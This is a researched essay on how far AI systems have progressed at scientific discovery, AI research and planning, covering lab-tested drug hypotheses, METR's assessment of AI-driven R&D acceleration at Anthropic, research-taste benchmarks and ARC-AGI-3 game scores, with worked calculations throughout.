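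- The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
- The Reflection agent reviews each draft for errors and novelty, as a peer reviewer would.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs.
- The Proximity agent groups similar ideas and removes duplicates.
- The Evolution agent rewrites the best hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending them.
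- The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and passes them on to the other agents.

The system ranks hypotheses using Elo ratings, as in chess. It compares two hypotheses in a simulated debate, then raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's. In the standard chess formula, a player rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. The ratings let the system sort many hypotheses without comparing every pair.

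Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. This suggests that longer runs produce better hypotheses, but the system rated its own output. The Meta-review agent reports what wins debates, so ratings could also rise because the other agents adapt to what the judge rates highly.

### Which predictions worked in the laboratory

Gottweis and colleagues therefore tested some of the proposals on living cells. They asked Co-Scientist to suggest existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists picked five drugs from its 30 highest-ranked candidates, and three of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

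One of the three, the melanoma drug binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations, but it had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial with heavily treated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis of clinical factors, Co-Scientist recommended the drug for frail, heavily treated patients because it interacts less with common antifungal medicines. That group is close to the one in the trial, so the two recommendations are hard to reconcile.

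The next test was harder because it allowed only drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, whereas it took 180 nanomolar to halve the growth of non-cancerous control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But for the other three types of leukaemia cell, it took 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so for two of the four types, the drug would harm the control cells before it did much to the cancer.

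Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations that should work better together than their separate effects would predict. The team tested seven combinations. Five worked this way in one type of leukaemia cell and three in another, but only two did in both. In liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, the system proposed three new targets and drugs to act on them. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue, and one of these drugs was already approved as a cancer treatment.

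These are good results for a system that reads papers but does no lab work. Experts deserve some of the credit, since they chose which proposals to test. To measure what the system added, we would need to know how often drugs that oncologists chose without it work in the same cells. Many drugs that work in a dish also fail in patients, because the body breaks them down too quickly or they damage other organs.

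In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, the system's top hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. Their own work had taken years, according to Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

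Comparing two days with several years is misleading, though. The microbiologists had to run experiments to show that their explanation was true, while Co-Scientist only had to suggest it. They had also chosen a question that they knew had a good answer. Even so, the system ranked the right idea first, and a laboratory given that idea at the start might have saved a lot of time.

### A comparison with experts

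Open research questions have no answer key, unlike those in Humanity's Last Exam, so comparing AI with scientists on them is much harder. Gottweis and colleagues asked seven biomedical researchers with doctorates to write 15 difficult research goals and give their best guess at a solution for each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually received higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses. However, these ratings, too, came from Co-Scientist's own rating system, and a quick best guess is a lower standard than a research proposal that a team has worked on for months.

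The experts also ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so its lead was small. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

In these tests, Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0 models, which are far behind the frontier models of late 2026. A current version would probably produce better hypotheses, but researchers would still have to test them in the laboratory to find out which are true.

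### Running experiments and choosing the next one

*Nature* published the Co-Scientist study on 19 May 2026, together with one on Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse. Robin can also analyse the results of some kinds of biological experiment and update its hypotheses. Nature Asia (2026) reports that it suggested targeting a process in retinal cells to treat an eye disease, using a drug that nobody had proposed for that disease before. Robin then proposed follow-up studies, which identified further possible targets. People still did the laboratory work, and the treatment would need preclinical and clinical trials.

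Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both systems mostly tested simple hypotheses that a particular drug would work for a particular disease. These hypotheses are valuable because a laboratory can act on them immediately. But *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a testable idea for a broader scientific discovery.

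Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a laboratory robot built for drug discovery. The system now studies brewer's yeast. According to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), it identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes with little human help, and it has made new discoveries.

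Yeast suits this kind of automation because it grows quickly and biologists already know a lot about it. Other robot laboratories work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but the title of Sisson's feature *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests how much they still depend on people.

| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
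|---|---|---|
| Reading | searches and combines published papers | know of failed experiments that nobody published |
| Forming a hypothesis | generates and ranks many candidates | set the goal and choose which candidates to test |
| Designing an experiment | drafts protocols | adapt them to the laboratory |
| Running it | controls robots for routine work | do most other laboratory work and repair the robots |
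| Interpreting it | analyses some kinds of data | judge what the result means for the field |
| Choosing what comes next | suggests follow-up experiments | decide which problems deserve years of work |

A system that does every step can learn from its own experiments. But evidence that AI can go from a hypothesis to an experiment and back to a better hypothesis is "still often anecdotal", according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026). Tests in biology are slower and more expensive than running a proof checker, and they often settle only part of the question. The KIRA6 result, for example, leaves open why one type of leukaemia cell is so much more sensitive than the others.

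The last step in the table may be the hardest to automate. In their review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems and to critical judgement, even as AI takes over more of the exploration and laboratory work.

### The abstraction barrier

All of Co-Scientist's successful proposals combined concepts that biologists already had, such as a known drug and a known disease. A decade of research can also produce new concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that today's models can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw data. People formed concepts such as force by observing and acting on the physical world, and models learned them from what people wrote. If the hypothesis is right, models' superhuman results come only from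 speed and memory.

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with no science from Isaac Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but no person of the time could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries, new instruments and the work of thousands of people. A model that failed would have failed to match all of that combined work, and without a telescope or a laboratory it would also have had far less evidence.

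Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a fairer version in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. This test is much harder than matching a median human, since only one person is known to have passed it.

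In *LLMs can't jump*, Hassabis's colleague Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that language models would fail. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case to predict a result, induction works out a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and could not deduce its starting assumptions from anything else. One of these assumptions came from a thought experiment in which a passenger in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences of such assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

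This claim seems too strong for explanations in general. Co-Scientist's idea about virus tails was a new explanation of a puzzling fact, at least for anyone who had not seen the unpublished work. But it needed no new concept, whereas general relativity replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time.

### Models that know only the past

Several groups have begun building models for tests like this one. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it evidence that physicists of that time could not explain. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. But the model usually failed, mostly imitating the language of old physics texts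 without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

Hla had also given the model a lot of help. According to the Hugging Face page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, training rewarded the model for reasoning about observations that contradicted the physics of its day, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal). Max Planck had to find his own problem. His formula for the radiation from hot objects already fitted the experiments well, but he kept looking for why it worked and concluded that energy comes in small packets.

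The failures are weak evidence for a barrier, because these models are poor at science in general. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that the basic version of GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. GPT-1900 was trained on about 22 billion tokens. Talkie, the largest model of this kind that its creators know of, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The project's next step, according to *Introducing talkie*, is a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two other models, one with 4 billion weights trained on 80 billion tokens and one with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens.

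A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge can leak into the training text through wrong dates or modern notes in old books. 张 reports that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a way to detect such leaks, using questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cut-off date suggest a leak. Testers also need the model's score on earlier events to check that it has learned its history, because a model that knows little about either period would pass the leak test without proving anything.

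### Finding laws and concepts in data

A team from Harvard and MIT tested whether AI can find a physical law in observations by training a model to predict the orbits of planets, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* describes. The model could predict orbits, but it hadn't learned Newton's law of gravity, which is the same for every planetary system. It instead behaved as if different systems had different laws, all of them wrong, according to 张.

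An older system did much better on a related task. Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook, and their program recovered every equation, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything*. This shows software can find exact laws when it searches for them. But the data already came as values of the right variables, such as mass, distance and force, so the program didn't have to invent those concepts.

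The best evidence against the barrier comes from mathematics. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the orbit study, considers the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 real conceptual progress. He thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions as well as using known ideas. The Riemann proof in November may contain larger ones. These results make it hard to argue that models can only recombine what people have written. They don't settle whether a model could form a new concept from measurements, because the mathematical problems were already stated in precise symbols.

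Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if the barrier held a single model at about human level, a large group of models could still become superintelligent. That would work for the many problems that need only existing concepts. It is less clear that it would help with problems that need new ones, since if a model cannot form a concept, a thousand copies of it might not be able to either.

### The speed of physical experiments

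A new concept also has to be tested in the physical world, and Genewein and colleagues call the resulting delay the "embodied bottleneck". Chemical reactions take time, and heavy objects can't move arbitrarily fast. Simulations avoid some of this delay, but nobody can simulate a new organism, or the weather over long periods, precisely enough to do without observations.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments that cannot run any faster, and suppose AI does everything else k times as fast:

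speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If waiting takes up half of a project's time, even instant thinking can at most double its speed. A project can finish ten years' work in one year only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the original time.

Some laboratory work might meet that condition. In the tests of leukaemia drug combinations, the cells spent three to four days with the drugs before anyone measured the result. If a human team completed one round a month, it would complete 120 in ten years. A system that started each four-day round as soon as the last one ended would complete about 91 in one year, and could run many experiments side by side. Better hypotheses would also reduce the number of rounds it needed.

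Medicine is much less favourable. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, and running more trials at the same time does not shorten it. Human researchers with a decade could finish the trial and start another, but an AI with one year could not finish the first. It could outdo them only by finding something measurable within months that reliably predicts survival, and confirming that it does would require data on patients followed for years.

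## AI research: measurable progress and weaker judgement

AI research experiments run on computers, so an agent can start many small experiments, read the results and change the code without anyone's help. Training a large model can still take months. To be superintelligent at AI research, a system would have to run a whole research programme better than a leading AI company does, which includes choosing what to study, carrying out the work and recognising when an idea is not worth pursuing.

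No system does this yet, but AI companies use their own models for much of the work, and one company has let outsiders measure the effect.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team worked on it for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

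METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's assessment that the models improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the benchmark estimate at about 1.9 times the earlier pace, and the uncertainty range for METR's overall conclusion at roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

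The estimate depends on which models it includes. It was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's latest internal models, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace. Internal models belong in the calculation because they show what Anthropic can build now. Lorica reports that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

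METR gave two reasons it might be overstating the result. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. The acceleration may also affect only tasks that software or a language model can grade, not the messier work that makes up much of research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the faster pace. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

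That guess implies a smaller effect than the headline figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, it has risen by 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be working at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI has multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation gives factors of about 1.2 and 2.1 for the two ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3.

Some parts of the work have sped up far more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. But Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual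 Anthropic researcher gets done.

An eightfold gain in coding can easily shrink to less than twofold for a whole project, for the same reason that slow experiments limit a fast scientist. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them relied on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

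The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

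In a document released in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

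Even if AI clearly doubled a company's pace of research, it would still be far from running the laboratory. The speedup could come from tools that write code and monitor experiments while staff still chose every experiment.

### A controlled test of faster work

A more direct way to measure AI's effect is to give some people AI, have others work without it, and compare them. METR tried this with software developers, but reported in February that its latest results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and its time records were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

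METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

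This compares two models released about four months apart, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI. That difference is probably larger. The comparison also covers only one task, and success on it can be measured exactly by the running time of the script. AI has become very good at this kind of work. Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

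### Working without a researcher in charge

METR (2026) also tested what Claude Mythos 5.2 could do alone, and described it as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The main evidence came from a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

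Those views date from 23 September, before METR had finished its assessment of Anthropic. Using much more internal information, METR reached a similar conclusion, that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Chan and Huamani add, however, that Anthropic's researchers saw significant signs that this could change soon. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, places that model well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

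An earlier test shows more clearly what was missing. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These choices come first in a project, so a team that picks the wrong measure can spend months improving a number that has little to do with its goal, however good its programmers are.

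Models are improving at loosely described work too. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude's success rate on its hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. An engineer who gives a vague instruction can usually still tell whether the resulting program is good, but judging whether a research question was good is much harder, even after someone has answered it.

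### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

Some of the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported on 20 November test this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

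Designing an evaluation is a fair sample of AI research because much of the field consists of finding ways to measure things. The designer has to identify an ability that matters, think of tasks that require it, and foresee how a model could score well without having it. No program can check whether the design is useful, so people have to judge it. METR's researchers are demanding judges because they design evaluations for a living, and a score of zero from them is less bad if they would rarely call a colleague's first draft useful either.

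Arguments are also a useful test because experiments can correct a researcher's bad reasoning, but some questions in AI safety concern systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have little except argument to go on. METR had already used LMCA, a collection of rated conceptual arguments, in its September evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Choosing between research proposals

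*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposed AI safety experiments will be more worthwhile, as a research manager must when the budget covers only one. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs on which the researchers said they were strongly confident in their judgement. A model gets a point for each pair in which it prefers the same proposal as the researchers.

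Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that human experts would score 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than guessing, but it is probably worse than the experts.

The answer key consists of opinions, and a model could disagree with the experts because it knew better. A rough calculation makes that unlikely here. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that a researcher and the answer key each identify it with probability q, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

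agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 77% gives a q of about 0.87, meaning that the answer key is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore score about 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time.

The calculation fails if experts tend to make the same mistakes, for example by undervaluing an unfashionable approach. A judge who valued that approach correctly could then score much lower than 87%. The discussions may have made shared mistakes more common, because people who talk through a disagreement influence each other. To check the experts' judgements, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many of the pairs and see which one the field learned more from.

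Models show a similar weakness in other subjects. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a report in which Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, in biology trials, overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

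The evidence is mixed. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses of "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Their own result suggests a possible reason for the disagreement. Once the question is fixed, a model can draw on established standards for a good experiment, which it can learn from thousands of published examples. Models could therefore do much better on a test of planning experiments than on a test of choosing questions.

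### Problems that come with a score

Models made training code 52 times as fast in the Anthropic test that Tom's Hardware describes, but they are poor at judging proposals. The difference is that a model working on code doesn't need to know in advance which of its ideas are good, because it can try a change, time the program and keep whatever works. In TASTE, it must judge a proposal before anyone has run anything.

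When tests take few resources, an agent can make up for weaker judgement by trying more ideas. In a hypothetical example, each of an expert's ideas has a 30% chance of working, and each of an agent's has a 5% chance. If the expert tries three ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the agent tries a hundred, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But if each test took so many resources that the agent could also try only three ideas, its chance would fall to 14%.

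Experiments on small models take little compute, and AI agents can run many of them. A full-size training run can occupy an AI company's best computers for months, so someone has to choose which ideas go into it. Small experiments help with that choice, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so someone has to judge which results will carry over.

People also do an important part of the research before a test like Anthropic's begins. They choose the code, decide that its speed is worth improving, and set up a way to measure it. This work resembles METR's evaluation-design task, in which none of the models' designs was useful to the people who asked for them. Models can already make very large improvements when they have a good measurement, but a laboratory that relied on them would still need someone to decide what to measure next.

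## Planning: unfamiliar games and long-running projects

Deciding what to measure next is a small example of planning, which means choosing actions now for the sake of a later result. A system that was superintelligent at planning would make plans lasting years, in an open world with rivals and surprises, that turned out better than those of the best governments and companies. A government that wants to replace coal power, for example, has to commit to new power stations a decade before they pay off. In the meantime, fuel prices change, suppliers bargain and the opposition promises to cancel the programme.

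Nobody has a test of that kind. Researchers use games and simulations instead, which show within hours whether a plan worked.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released 135 small video games in March 2026 to test how well AI handles unfamiliar situations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing happens until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

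In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another releases paint. The player has to work out that a picture in the top left corner is a target to copy, and that the container must face the right way before the paint comes out. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered.

Solving a level is not enough for full marks, because the score depends on how many actions it took. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the AI needs a, the level's score is:

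(h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves costs nothing.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game once. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. Official AI scores come from a different set of 55 games, so they aren't strictly comparable with that estimate.

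### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

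Most of these scores come from ARC Prize, and the standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In November, Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower standard score of 79% for Fable 5.2.

The early models failed mostly because they could not turn what they saw into a theory of the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored under 1%. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that a key turned the container and had seen paint come out by its sixth, but it never connected the two. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

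Success could also mislead a model. In the game ka59, which has two characters and two targets, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push things, and the model kept its false theory and never recovered.

By July, Opus 5 had solved five games that no earlier model had, four of them at least as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. With the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize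 found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

The model still costs far more than human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

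Some of the original difficulty may have come from seeing the grid rather than from planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than AI. The copies were only approximate because some of the puzzles are spatial and can't be fully expressed in text. If the result holds more widely, part of the rise since March reflects better perception.

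### Whether the adapted setup does the planning

The standard setup gives a model very little help beyond stating that it is playing a game and should win. It carries the model's visible reply over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes, but it discards the private reasoning behind each move. When OpenAI examined it in July, the setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, using only its notes and the recent moves.

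The adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the model summarises it, which OpenAI calls compaction. In OpenAI's own test on the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

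The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, and ARC Prize does not let models run code or search the web without declaring it. The setup only lets the model remember its own thoughts, as the human testers could. The model therefore came up with the plans that produced the 100% score itself.

The lower scores still measure something useful. In the standard setup, a model has to decide what it will need to know later and write it down, as does anyone running a project that lasts for years. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap suggests that it is much better at playing the games than at taking notes on them, while Fable 5.2 loses only about 16 points.

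Other harnesses supply part of the method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, with no change to their weights. The figure somewhat overstates their performance, because Fable 5 replayed every game on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80, and the better score counted.

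Such methods don't always carry over to new games. ARC Prize tested a Duke University harness developed on three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game and left it at 0% on another. But good general methods can help weaker models score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition.

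The newest models need less of this help. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a route finder, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what it saw. Zeng and colleagues had designed a similar method for earlier models.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

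A 2025 dispute was also about whether low scores came from the models or from the test conditions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves.

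The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size, around ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. They even produced less reasoning as they approached that size, and giving them the algorithm did not prevent the collapse. Many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that long solutions ran into the limit on how much a model can write. It also pointed out that the Apple researchers had counted failures on unsolvable river-crossing puzzles as errors. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together, and there is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could handle 15 disks.

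Lawsen was right about the river crossings, but the output limit explains less of the Tower of Hanoi failures than the reply suggested. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, a complete answer is around 10,000 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. Answers would exceed the limit only from about 13 disks, which take 8,191 moves. At ten disks, the models probably failed because they made mistakes in a long, repetitive task.

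Later work supports this. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model proposed one move, and a vote among several calls chose the move to make. The prompts contained the strategy, so the task required reliable execution but almost no planning. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of planning because its players have to find the strategy themselves.

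### How small errors add up

Reliability matters a great deal in long plans. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the plan, then n steps all succeed with probability p^n. At 95% per step, a plan with 50 steps succeeds only about 8% of the time:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

An even chance of finishing 50 steps requires 98.6% reliability at each one. For a thousand steps, it requires 99.93%.

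These figures assume that nobody ever corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that the agent notices a share d of its errors, undoes them and tries the step again. The plan then succeeds with probability:

(p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)))^n

If p is still 0.95 and the agent catches nine errors in ten, its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to about 77%. If it catches 99 in a hundred, the chance is about 97%. Catching more mistakes can therefore help a long plan more than making each step modestly more reliable.

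Mistakes are easier to correct in games than in long-running projects. In ARC-AGI-3, the result of each action appears at once, and some games have an undo key. A company that builds its factory in the wrong country finds out years later and can't undo the decision.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but the mistake in ka59 was a false belief that spoiled every later step. An agent that misunderstands its situation will make the same choice each time, and a vote among several copies of the model won't catch the error if they all share the belief.

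### Simulated businesses and long games

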